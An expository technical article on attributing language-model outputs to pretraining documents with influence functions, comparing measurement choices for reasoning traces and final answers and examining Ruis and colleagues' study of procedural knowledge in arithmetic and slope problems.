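# Attributing reasoning traces and final answers of language models to pretraining data

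## Measurement functions and influence scores

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples made a model behave as it does. For a large language model, most of those examples are pretraining documents, which are the web pages, code, books and other text that developers first train the model on. An attribution method gives each document a score for its contribution to a particular output, and researchers can then read the highest-scoring documents.

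In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave two prompts to a model from Cohere's Command R series with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The first was to calculate (7 - 4) * 7, thinking step by step. The model worked out the bracket as 3, multiplied by 7 and gave 21. The second was "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?" The model answered Mount Everest, in the Himalayas, at 29,029 feet. Attribution aims to identify which pretraining documents are responsible for each completion.

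When a model gives Everest's height as 29,029 feet, it probably learned the number from pages that state it. The source of a correct answer to (7 - 4) * 7 is less clear. The model may have combined two memorized results, 7 - 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21, which may both occur many times in the corpus. Or it may have learned to evaluate brackets from thousands of worked examples with other numbers, in which case the documents containing these particular results need not matter much. The completion looks the same either way, so we have to examine the training data to distinguish the two explanations. This requires a numerical measure of how responsible a document is for a completion.

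### Text as probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining teaches the model next-token prediction by adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. The model generates text by sampling a token from its probabilities, appending it and repeating.

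The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and text of probability p carries −ln p nats. For example, a three-token completion with token probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 has probability 0.09 and carries about 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 2.41 nats, most of them from the last token, which was the hardest to predict. The loss on a document, which pretraining reduces, is the same sum over the document's tokens.

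A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, here the lines about the bracket and the multiplication. The model assigns probabilities to these tokens as it does to any others. A query is a prompt together with the completion whose likelihood we want to explain. A document is a piece of pretraining text that receives a score, often a 512-token excerpt rather than a whole page.

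### Giving one document a little more weight

The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to remove the document from the training data, retrain and compare. This requires one pretraining run per document. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the derivation here follows that paper.

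Write θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training documents. Suppose training has found the θ that makes J as small as possible. Now give one document z a little extra weight ε, so that the thing to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best parameters shift as ε grows; call them θ(ε). At any minimum the gradient is zero (the gradient, written ∇, lists how steeply a quantity rises as each parameter rises), so

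∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Rearranging,

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

That is how the parameters move. What one cares about is some number computed from the model's output, the measurement function f. By the chain rule its rate of change is the gradient of f multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

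influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The influence formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's loss gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the document more predictable. The inverse Hessian rescales this movement. The parameters shift little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving there would worsen the fit to the rest of the corpus, and they shift a lot where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of f then converts the shift into a change in the measurement. If the measurement is the log-probability of a completion, a document scores high when making it more predictable also makes the completion more likely, near zero when the two are unrelated, and below zero when making the document more predictable makes the completion less likely.

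The formula gives a rate, and one extra copy of a document among N carries a weight of only 1/N. Grosse and colleagues read the scores they report as the predicted effect of that one copy. A score of 1 means that the log-probability of the completion goes up by 1, so that its probability rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Scores that large hardly occur. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a single sequence above 1, although the completions carried far more than one nat. No document was responsible for a completion in the way that a book is responsible for a quotation from it. The influence was not spread evenly either: in their 22-billion-parameter model the top 1 percent of sequences held between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. (They call this a crude measure, since it throws the negative scores away.)

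High influence scores can reflect different kinds of similarity to the query. Anthropic's summary of its own work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, describes one query that was a chain-of-thought answer to a math word problem. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequence shared the word "clip" with the query but was otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence explained the reasoning for a similar problem.

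Influence scores are hard to compare across completions of different lengths, because longer completions usually contain more nats of information and give a document more opportunity to influence them. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the completion's information content to get influence per nat. For example, a hypothetical score of 0.1 is 0.005 per nat for a completion of 20 nats and 0.025 per nat for a completion of 4 nats.

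### EK-FAC

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian H in the formula has more than 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). They first replace the Hessian with the closely related Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction ("damping") so that an inverse exists. They then treat the layers of the network as independent, which reduces the matrix to one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the incoming signal and the error signal coming back from the output. If these two signals are statistically independent, the block factors into two much smaller matrices that can be inverted separately. These steps make up the older K-FAC method. The eigenvalue correction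 keeps the directions given by this factoring but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the actual gradients. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation, but the same fit can be reused for every query to the same model. Grosse and colleagues apply EK-FAC only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and hold the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, fixed. They accept that this probably misses some influence. It is less certain whether the eigenvalue correction is worth the extra computation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement from it in much smaller models and used plain K-FAC.

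### Choosing the measurement

Of the three factors in the formula, only ∇f changes from one query to the next. The document's loss gradient depends on the document and the model, and the Hessian depends on the training data and the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore multiply ∇f by the inverse curvature once per query, store the result in compressed form, and then make a single pass through the documents, comparing each document's gradient with dozens of stored queries at once. The pass still takes so much compute that Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the corpus, and they could fit only about 80 questions into memory. If one scores the same documents against two measurements of the same completion, with the same model and curvature estimate, any difference between the two rankings comes from the measurement.

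The measurement can be any function that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Sindlinger and colleagues note that most attribution work does much the same by using the loss on the query, which is a log-probability with its sign flipped. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which training sentences support a model's grammar, testing the model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured the difference between the two log-probabilities, passed through a logistic function that gives most weight to the pairs on which the model's preference is weak or wrong. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model prefers the grammatical sentence, would not work because it stays flat as the parameters change and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero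 or undefined.

Ruis and colleagues faced the same difficulty with right and wrong answers and used the likelihood of the completion as a proxy for accuracy. This is reasonable, but it means that a high-scoring document is one that makes that particular completion more likely, whether or not the completion is correct.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output string with the strength of an internal direction in the network that represents a concept, such as "evil". They argue that scoring a single string favours documents that share its wording or syntax, even when the researcher is interested in a broader behaviour. If they are right, the choice of f affects which kinds of document rank highest as well as the size of the scores. For the sum with the bracket, even a plain log-probability could cover the steps, the answer or both. Ruis and colleagues measured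 the whole completion.

### Sensitivity and history

The derivation of influence scores supports reading a score as how much less likely the completion would have been without the document in the corpus only if training reached the minimum of a loss that has only one minimum. Developers stop training large networks well before that point, and such networks usually have many equally good solutions. The plain-language account that Ruis, Mozes and colleagues give of their study nevertheless defines the score roughly as the effect of including the document and retraining.

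Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, studied the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining on a range of smaller networks. Most of it arose because retraining starts from fresh random parameters while the formula starts from the trained ones, because damping holds the parameters near their current values, and because the networks had not converged. The approximation errors themselves were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They concluded that influence functions are instead good estimates of how the parameters would shift if one changed the weight of one example while keeping both the network's predictions and its parameters close to their current values. They named this the proximal Bregman response function. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this function rather than against retraining, and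 left open how well the function captures what happens over a whole training run.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, reach a similar view by starting from a practical constraint. Outsiders usually have a model's final parameters but cannot rerun its training, so they can measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example but not what the example contributed during training. To measure this sensitivity, Wei, Padhi and colleagues continue training from the final parameters, once on the full training set and once without the example, compare the outputs, and average over many random orderings of the data. They then derive influence functions, including EK-FAC, as approximations to this procedure, without assuming that the loss is convex or that training had converged.

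The approximation was mediocre when Wei and colleagues tested it on tabular, image and text data. Simple products of gradients, with no Hessian, matched further training best at first, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched it as closely as the simple products did at their peak. On the image and text data, agreement was so low that Wei and colleagues acknowledge there may be no real similarity. The models were small compared with Command R (the text model was a fine-tuned BERT), and nobody can run the same check on a full pretraining corpus, so how far the result carries over is a matter of judgement.

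*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) emphasizes that retraining on the same data with a different random initialization or batch order yields a different model, so "the model without this document" is really a distribution of models. The paper also shows, without assuming convexity, that influence functions arise as a limiting case of differentiating through the training process. This ties the scores to training more closely than the textbook derivation does, and may help explain why they work as well as they do.

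Still, the cautious reading is safer for both queries. Everest's height must appear on a great many pages. A model retrained without one of them would almost certainly still give 29,029 feet, though the pages together are surely why it does. A high score on one such page means that giving it slightly more weight would make the completion more likely in the current model, but it does not show that the model learned the height from that page.

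## Where the measurement can be placed on a reasoned answer

For a completion like the one to (7 - 4) * 7, write x for the prompt, r for the reasoning trace and a for the final answer. The model writes the trace first, so p(r | x) is the probability that it produces these particular steps, and p(a | x, r) is the probability that it then finishes with this answer, with the prompt and the steps both in its context. Each choice of measurement comes with its own question about what a little more weight on one document would do:

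- Full-completion measure, log p(r, a | x). Would the model be more likely to write these steps, in these words, followed by this answer?
- Trace-only measure, log p(r | x). Would it be more likely to write these steps, whatever came after them?
- Answer-given-trace measure, log p(a | x, r). With these steps already on the page, would it be more likely to finish with this answer?
- Direct-answer measure, log p₀(a | x). Would it be more likely to give this answer straight away, with no steps?
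- Summed measure, log Σ p(r, a | x), where the sum runs over every possible trace r. Would it be more likely to arrive at this answer by any route at all?

The subscript in p₀ marks a change of context, which is needed to keep the model from reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) does this by giving the model an empty thinking block, appending "Therefore, the final answer is", and letting the model complete the sentence.

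Published work tends to use the same symbols, log p(a | x), for the direct-answer measure and the summed measure. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) uses them for a model that outputs only the answer, while *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses them for a model that reasons first, with the traces summed out. The two quantities can differ greatly. Pengmei and colleagues trained the same small transformer twice on synthetic facts, once to give only answers and once to write its steps first. When sorting three entities by some attribute, tested on entities that had appeared in no training exercise of this kind, the version with steps got 92 percent right and the version without got 18 percent. Documents that help a model sort when it writes out its steps therefore need not help it when it answers directly.

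All of this notation also requires a decision about where the trace stops. The 7-billion-parameter model's completion ends with "3 * 7 = 21", followed by "Therefore, the answer to the expression is 21." The answer-given-trace measure is about copying a number from the line above if the answer is the 21 in the closing sentence, but about multiplication if the trace stops at "3 * 7 =". *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treats the closing sentence as part of the trace and reads the answer off it with a fixed rule, so p(a | x, r) is always 0 or 1 and does not depend on the parameters. The answer-given-trace measure then has no gradient, so every document scores zero on it and all the influence belongs to the trace.

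### Summing over traces

The full-completion measure is tied to one wording and one method. The model could equally well have multiplied out, 7 * 7 - 4 * 7 = 49 - 28 = 21. Zhu and colleagues make the corresponding complaint about training: fine-tuning on a single reference solution pushes down the probability of other solutions that are just as valid. The summed measure removes the dependence on one solution, and its gradient has a simple form. Let P be the summed probability, P = Σ p(r, a | x). Then

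∇log P = ∇P / P = Σ ∇p(r, a | x) / P

For any probability, ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

∇log P = Σ [p(r, a | x) / P] ∇log p(r, a | x)

The bracketed term is p(r | x, a), the probability that the model produced trace r given that it ended at answer a. These probabilities sum to one over all traces and are zero for traces that end at a different answer. So the gradient of the summed measure is a weighted average of full-completion gradients over the traces that lead to the answer, with more weight on likelier traces. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* derives the general formula for models with an unobserved variable, and Phan and colleagues apply it to chains of thought by treating the trace as that variable.

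A document's influence score on the summed measure is likewise the weighted average of its full-completion scores over all the traces that reach the answer.

In an example with invented probabilities, a model can write only three traces for (7 - 4) * 7. With probability 0.6 it evaluates the bracket first and gets 21, with probability 0.1 it multiplies out and also gets 21, and with probability 0.3 it ignores the bracket, computes 7 - 28 and gets -21. The summed probability of 21 is 0.7. Suppose the completion under study is the bracket-first trace, and a little extra weight on a document that explains multiplying out moves 0.01 of probability from that trace to the multiplying-out trace. The document's full-completion score is about -0.017, the change in log probability when 0.6 falls to 0.59. Its summed score is zero, because the model is exactly as likely to reach 21 as before. If the 0.01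 comes from the faulty trace instead, the summed score is about 0.014, because the model is now more likely to reach 21, and the full-completion score is zero, because the probability of the bracket-first trace hasn't changed.

Summing over every possible trace is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with length, but one can sample many answers to the question, discard the traces that end in a different answer, and average the gradients of the rest. Phan and colleagues use sampling for training. They keep one correct trace per question in memory and replace it whenever a new sample is also correct, which takes 1/P attempts on average. Zhu and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt and weight each token of a trace by how much more likely this makes it. Attribution is easier than training here because the parameters stay fixed. With P at 0.7, ten correct traces take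 about fourteen attempts. Since their ten gradients are averaged into one, the compute-heavy pass through the documents takes no more compute than it would for a single trace.

Ruis and colleagues scored one completion per question. If a completion is sampled from the model's own probabilities and ends in a, its trace is a random draw from p(r | x, a), so its full-completion scores are unbiased but noisy estimates of the summed scores. The amount of noise depends on how much a document's score varies between correct traces, which cannot be estimated from a single completion.

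The summed measure also matches how people often use reasoning models. Phan and colleagues point out that self-consistency, which samples many traces and takes the most common answer, is a way to find the answer with the highest summed probability.

Others have averaged over questions rather than traces. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, wanted to know which fine-tuning examples improve a model's mathematics or coding in general. They measured the mean log-likelihood of correct answers to 100 problems drawn at random from those the model had solved. A document's score is the mean of its scores on these problems, which suits a question about general ability but cannot show where a particular answer came from.

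### Adding the parts of a score

The probability of writing the trace and then the answer is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer after it. In logarithms,

log p(r, a | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for every document

full-completion score = trace-only score + answer-given-trace score

provided that all three use the same model and the same curvature estimate. Anyone who has two of these scores can work out the third by subtraction. The equality is exact for EK-FAC itself, but the compressed storage of query gradients disturbs it slightly. When Ruis and colleagues tested compression on a model with 124 million parameters, the resulting scores correlated at 0.96 with scores from uncompressed gradients. Dividing by the size of the document's gradient, which they do before reading the top documents, does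 no harm, because both parts get the same divisor. Methods that first scale each query gradient to length one, such as cosine similarity, break the equality altogether.

The direct-answer measure is not part of this sum. It uses a different context, so it cannot be calculated from the full-completion, trace-only and answer-given-trace scores.

Dividing by information content changes the picture. Let n_r be the nats in the trace and n_a the nats in the answer after the trace. The full completion has n_r + n_a nats, and a little rearranging gives

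full score per nat = [n_r / (n_r + n_a)] × (trace score per nat) + [n_a / (n_r + n_a)] × (answer score per nat)

This is a weighted average, and each part's weight is its share of the nats.

In the (7 - 4) * 7 example, with invented numbers, suppose the trace has a negative log-probability of 3 nats, meaning the model had about a 5 percent chance of writing exactly those words. Suppose the model then gives the answer 21 a probability of 0.98, which adds 0.02 nats. The answer's share of the total is 0.02 / 3.02, or about 0.7 percent.

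A document might have a raw score of 0.03 on the trace and 0.001 on the answer. Per nat, that is 0.01 for the trace and about 0.05 for the answer, so relative to information the document matters about five times as much to the answer. Its score per nat on the full completion is 0.031 / 3.02, or 0.0103, which is almost the same as on the trace alone. For the answer to contribute as much as the trace, the document's score per nat would have to be about 150 times as high on the answer as on the trace.

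If the same model, made to answer at once, gives 21 a probability of 0.4, the answer has a negative log-probability of 0.92 nats. That is about 45 times as high as for the same answer after the trace, because the trace removes most of the uncertainty about the answer. This should be usual for a model that reasons well. Phan and colleagues justify their all-or-nothing treatment of the answer by saying that a good rationale should leave no doubt about it.

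The per-nat scores that Ruis and colleagues report for reasoning questions are in effect scores for the traces, and their phrase "influence on reasoning traces" is accurate. However, their evidence that the scores can serve as a proxy for accuracy comes from tasks with short answers. They fine-tuned models on two reading-comprehension datasets and found that accuracy fell when they removed the most influential examples. The answers are mostly a word or a few words in one dataset and a single token in the other. This result supports the measure for direct answers, but it is much weaker support for a measure in which the answer has under 1 percent of the weight.

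The trace also contains more than mathematics. Ruis and colleagues kept only question types that the model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, so it must have given the correct digits fairly high probability. If it had an 80 percent chance of writing all the right digits for a sum, those digits would account for −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. In a trace of 3 nats, that leaves 2.8 for everything else, such as whether to open with "First" or "To solve this", write "parentheses" or "brackets", or number the steps. The split will differ in real completions, but a document can still score high on the trace-only measure by making this style of explanation more likely, even if it has little to do with subtraction.

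### Near-certain tokens

There is a second way of seeing why the answer after a trace counts for so little. Let p be the probability of one token, and let ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. Differentiating,

∇ℓ = ∇p / p + ∇p / (1 − p) = ∇p / [p (1 − p)]

and since ∇log p = ∇p / p,

∇log p = (1 − p) ∇ℓ

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this identity: the gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by 1 − p. The paper also shows that the log-odds gradient does not vanish as p approaches 1. Measured at the network's output scores, before they are converted to probabilities, its length always lies between 1 and about 1.41. The log-probability gradient therefore vanishes only because of the factor 1 − p, which is 0.6 at p = 0.4 and 0.02 at p = 0.98. For the same log-odds gradient, a token with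 p = 0.98 contributes a thirtieth as much as one with p = 0.4.

For a one-token answer, measuring log p instead of the log-odds does not change which documents rank highest, because it multiplies every document's score by the same factor, 1 − p. Dividing by the answer's nats, −ln p, mostly cancels this factor. The score per nat is the log-odds score times (1 − p) / (−ln p), which is 0.99 at p = 0.98 and 0.65 at p = 0.4. A near-certain answer therefore has an ordinary score per nat when measured on its own. Its contribution becomes negligible only when it is divided by the combined nats of the answer and a long trace.

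With several tokens the order can change. The log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of the log-odds gradients, each shrunk by its own factor of 1 − p. Adding up the log-odds instead gives every token a factor of 1. Imagine a trace of two tokens, one at probability 0.5 and one at 0.98, and two documents with these invented scores:

| | Log-odds score on the token at 0.5 | Log-odds score on the token at 0.98 | Score on log-probability | Score on summed log-odds |
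|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| Document B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.11 |

Document A ranks higher on the log-probability and Document B ranks higher on the log-odds. The ranking can change in this way only if one computes the log-odds token by token. Taking the log-odds of the whole trace's probability multiplies every document's log-probability score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

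Yu and colleagues did not try this on reasoning. In their fact-tracing experiments, each answer is one token, the query always uses log-odds, and they change only the loss on the training documents. Those documents have many tokens, so the reweighting that came with better rankings was applied to the documents' tokens. They list single-token answers as a limitation and suggest multi-step reasoning as an extension.

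Log-odds aren't obviously a better choice than log-probability for a trace. In "7 - 4 = 3", the 3 is the token that requires subtraction, but a competent model is nearly certain of it, so it has almost no influence on a log-probability measurement. Token-level log-odds would restore its influence, which might help someone looking for the sources of the model's arithmetic. They would also restore the influence of closing punctuation and numbers copied from the prompt, because the model is just as certain of those. Log-probability at least has a plain meaning, since a change in it is a change in how likely the model is to write the text.

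### Steps that are wrong

All of this assumes that the trace is a sound route to the answer, but one completion in Ruis and colleagues reaches a correct answer through faulty steps. The task was to find the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47). The 7-billion-parameter model computed the difference in x, 74 - 93 = -19, and the difference in y, 47 - 28 = 19, and wrote their ratio as 19/-19 = 1/-1, which is already the correct answer, -1. It then added a fifth step, multiplying the ratio by -1 "to reverse the direction of the line", and wrote the result as -1/1 = -1. Reversing the direction of a line does not change its slope, so the step was unnecessary, and multiplying 1/-1 by -1 gives 1. The final answer is correct only because the model also did this multiplication wrong.

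The full-completion measure includes the fifth step, so any document that makes that bad step likelier gets credit for it, counted the same way as credit for explaining slopes correctly. A page on perpendicular lines might be one such document, since finding a perpendicular slope does involve inverting the ratio and multiplying by -1, but this is a guess because nobody has traced that step. The bad step may even count for more than its length suggests, because odd text tends to have low probability and the factor 1 − p is larger for low-probability tokens.

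Measuring elsewhere does not solve the problem. The trace-only measure includes the bad step in full. The answer-given-trace measure leaves the step out of the score but keeps it in the context, so it mostly measures the copying of -1 from the line above. The summed measure averages over every trace that ends in -1, valid or not, so if the model often adds this step, the step will make up a large share of the average. Excluding it would mean restricting the sum to valid traces, which requires a way to check them.

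Such a check exists for one family of synthetic grade-school word problems. Their generator records which quantities each step must use, so a program can verify a trace line by line. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, always with valid traces, and then tested them on longer ones. Among correct answers, 0.5 percent had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5 percent at 20, and 31.6 percent (750 of 2,376) at 23.

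About half of those 750 traces parsed and had correct arithmetic but did not fit the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. The final answer can still be correct if the wrong quantity happens to have the same value as the right one. All the arithmetic in these problems is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible values, and such coincidences should be more common than in ordinary arithmetic. The percentages probably do not carry over to slopes and brackets.

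The 0.5 percent figure may be the better guide to the questions in Ruis and colleagues, which were of types that the model could answer reliably. But the few completions they print include an invalid trace, and they do not report checking the rest. Readers therefore cannot tell from the rankings how much of the influence belongs to bad steps.

Pengmei and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch. Early in training, their models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting their own reasoning steps, but later the steps and answers agreed. In the word problems, Puduppully and colleagues saw the same gap even after doubling the number of training steps. However, Pengmei and colleagues tested new entities in problems of a length seen in training, whereas the gap in the word problems appeared on problems longer than any in training.

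### Steps that make no difference

Whether a reasoning step is valid does not determine whether it is useful. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. The resulting model still correctly answered 82 percent of problems of up to 15 operations, though every trace it wrote was irrelevant to the problem. A model trained without traces reached 88 percent, so the mismatched traces evidently did not help. For a model like that, measuring only the trace would lead to documents related to the irrelevant text. Measuring the full completion would give mostly the same result, because the trace accounts for most of the nats. Attributing the answer would require measuring the answer alone.

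In another version, they scrambled the tokens in roughly the first 30 percent of each trace's sentences. None of the traces this model wrote passed the checker. Yet at 15 operations it got 75 percent of answers right, compared with 25 percent for the model with no traces, so it was using the unreadable text to reach its answers. Here the documents that support the trace do matter to the answer, even though no reader could follow the steps.

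Scalena and colleagues looked for idle steps in larger reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then its second, and so on, each time closing the thinking block and making the model answer. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, rather than building gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. After the boundary, the model kept writing, often rechecking its work and expressing doubt, but its answer stayed the same. Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

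They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for hard competition problems. With 20 percent of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95 percent if they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. So the late steps matter much less than the early ones, but they still have some effect, since changing half of their numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

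If this holds for the completion under study, a good part of a full-completion score can come from text that the answer does not depend on. For Gemma, such text would often make up more than three quarters of the trace by length, though its share of the nats could differ. The trace-only measure has the same problem. The answer-given-trace measure avoids this text, but by the end of the trace the answer is nearly certain and its gradient has almost vanished.

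The cutting procedure also allows a measurement partway through the trace. If rᵢ is the first i sentences of the trace, the measurement is log p(a | x, rᵢ). This is the direct-answer measure when i is zero and the answer-given-trace measure when i is the full length of the trace. Just before the boundary, the useful early steps are in the context but the model is still uncertain of the answer, so the answer has a loss of many nats. A high score there would mean that the document helps the model get from a half-finished solution to the right answer. Measuring the boundary sentence separately would identify the documents that influenced the step that settles the answer.

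This would be of little use for (7 - 4) * 7 if the model can do the sum without writing anything down, because there may be no boundary to find. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model already answered correctly with an empty thinking block, and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their boundaries therefore describe problems on which reasoning clearly helped.

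## Reasoning and documents that teach a procedure

Ruis and colleagues designed their study to test whether a model answers a problem like (7 - 4) * 7 by using stored results or a learned way of handling brackets. Knowing how to handle brackets is procedural knowledge, which means knowing how to solve a type of problem rather than the answer to one instance. In a plain-language account online, first author Laura Ruis writes that she began the project expecting the models to rely on answers they had already seen, and that the results surprised her.

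### Models, documents and queries

Ruis and colleagues also studied a model with 35 billion parameters (35B), which Cohere had pretrained on the same data as the model with 7 billion (7B). To choose documents for scoring, they went through the training data in the order the models had seen it and drew six random examples from every batch. This gave 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, with roughly the same mix of sources as the whole corpus. They wrote 100 queries for each model: 40 factual, 40 reasoning and 20 controls. Across the two models, this produced 200 rankings of the 5 million documents, or a billion scores.

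The reasoning queries cover three kinds of school mathematics. The 7B model got 20 two-step arithmetic problems like (7 - 4) * 7, and the 35B model got 20 equations like 5x + 21 = 91 to solve for x. Both models got the same 20 questions about the slope of the line through two points. Every reasoning prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step.

The questions had to be easy so that the models could reach the required 80 percent accuracy, measured on trial sets of 100. The numbers in the sums run from 0 to 20 and the answers are positive. Coordinates and coefficients run from 0 to 100. The unknown in an equation is always positive and called x, since the 35B model could not do the task reliably with other letters. No answer is a fraction. Judging by the percentages in the paper, the 7B model still got only 27 of its 40 reasoning questions right.

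Each model's factual set has 20 questions that the model answers correctly and 20 that it gets wrong, and 16 of the 40 questions are in both models' sets.

The controls resemble these questions but have the answer in the prompt. A factual control describes a planet called Zog whose tallest mountain, Wirtu, is 29,029 feet tall, and asks for the name and height of Zog's largest mountain. A reasoning control states that a line has a slope of -22 and asks for the slope, again with the instruction to think step by step. If a pattern in the scores comes from the look or topic of the questions, it should also show up for the controls.

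The authors used the full-completion measure, per nat, for every query. They fitted EK-FAC on 100,000 documents spread evenly over pretraining. To make the fit feasible, they split the curvature matrices into two blocks for the 7B model and four for the 35B. In their test on a 124-million-parameter model, compressing the query gradients alone gave a correlation of 0.96 with the full method. Also splitting the matrices lowered it to 0.95 with two blocks and 0.93 with four. Like Grosse and colleagues, they cover only the feed-forward layers and hold attention fixed.

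Models straight out of pretraining follow instructions poorly, so Ruis and colleagues generated the completions with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow requests. They took the query gradients from these versions, but the document gradients and the curvature from the base models. To combine them, they assumed that they could ignore the curvature of the fine-tuning stage and set it to the identity matrix. The method doesn't score the fine-tuning data, which could matter for the wording of the traces. Numbered steps, or an opening like "First, let's evaluate", may well come from fine-tuning examples, but the method can attribute them only to pretraining documents.

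### What a correlation between two queries measures

Each query has a list of 5 million scores, one per document. Ruis and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the lists for every pair of queries. A correlation of 1 means that two lists have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A page that explains slopes should score high on all 20 slope questions, while a page that contains 64 - 20 = 44 should score high on only one. The lists for slope questions should therefore correlate if explanatory pages dominate, but not if the model retrieves stored answers.

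Dividing by nats plays no part here, since dividing all of a query's scores by the same number leaves its correlations unchanged.

The influence formula shows more exactly what the correlation picks up. Write g_q for the gradient of the log-probability of completion q, and g_d for the loss gradient of document d. The score is −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d. Taking the covariance of the scores of two queries, q and q′, over all the documents gives

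cov(q, q′) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ g_q′

where C is the covariance matrix of the document gradients. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into the correlation. C and H are the same for every pair of queries to a model, so only the two query gradients change from pair to pair. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between those gradients, in a geometry that the corpus and the curvature fix. It measures how far the same change of parameters would make both completions more likely. A high value is what one would expect if a body of documents taught a shared method, but it does not require one, because two completions that are nearly the same text will also have nearly the same gradient.

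A completion's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so the gradients of two completions can be treated as a shared part plus a part specific to each. If the specific parts are unrelated and of similar size, the correlation between the two completions' scores equals the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wording and layout account for 50 percent of the variance in a slope completion's scores, the method for 40 percent and the particular numbers for 10 percent. Two completions with the same wording and method would correlate at 0.9, two that share only the method at 0.4, and two that share only the wording at 0.5. The first correlation would also be 0.9 if wording accounted for 10 percent and method for 80, so separating the two effects requires pairs that share only one of them.

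### Correlations within and across tasks

The average correlation is 0.32 among the 7B model's slope questions and 0.16 among the 35B model's linear equations. The control that gives the slope as -22 has an average correlation of only 0.05 with the 7B model's slope questions. Factual questions are almost uncorrelated with each other, with averages of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B.

Ruis and colleagues also report p-values, all below 4 in 100 million for the correlated reasoning queries. These p-values are of little use because, with 5 million documents, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.0004. Even a correlation of 0.002 would be statistically significant by any usual test. The correlations within a task matter only if they are larger than those that arise for other reasons.

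The study also made that comparison. For each task, it took the highest correlation between any of the task's queries and any query outside the task, then counted how many pairs within the task exceeded it. Twenty queries make 190 pairs, and the 40 factual queries make 780.

| Task | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation | Highest correlation within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
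| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
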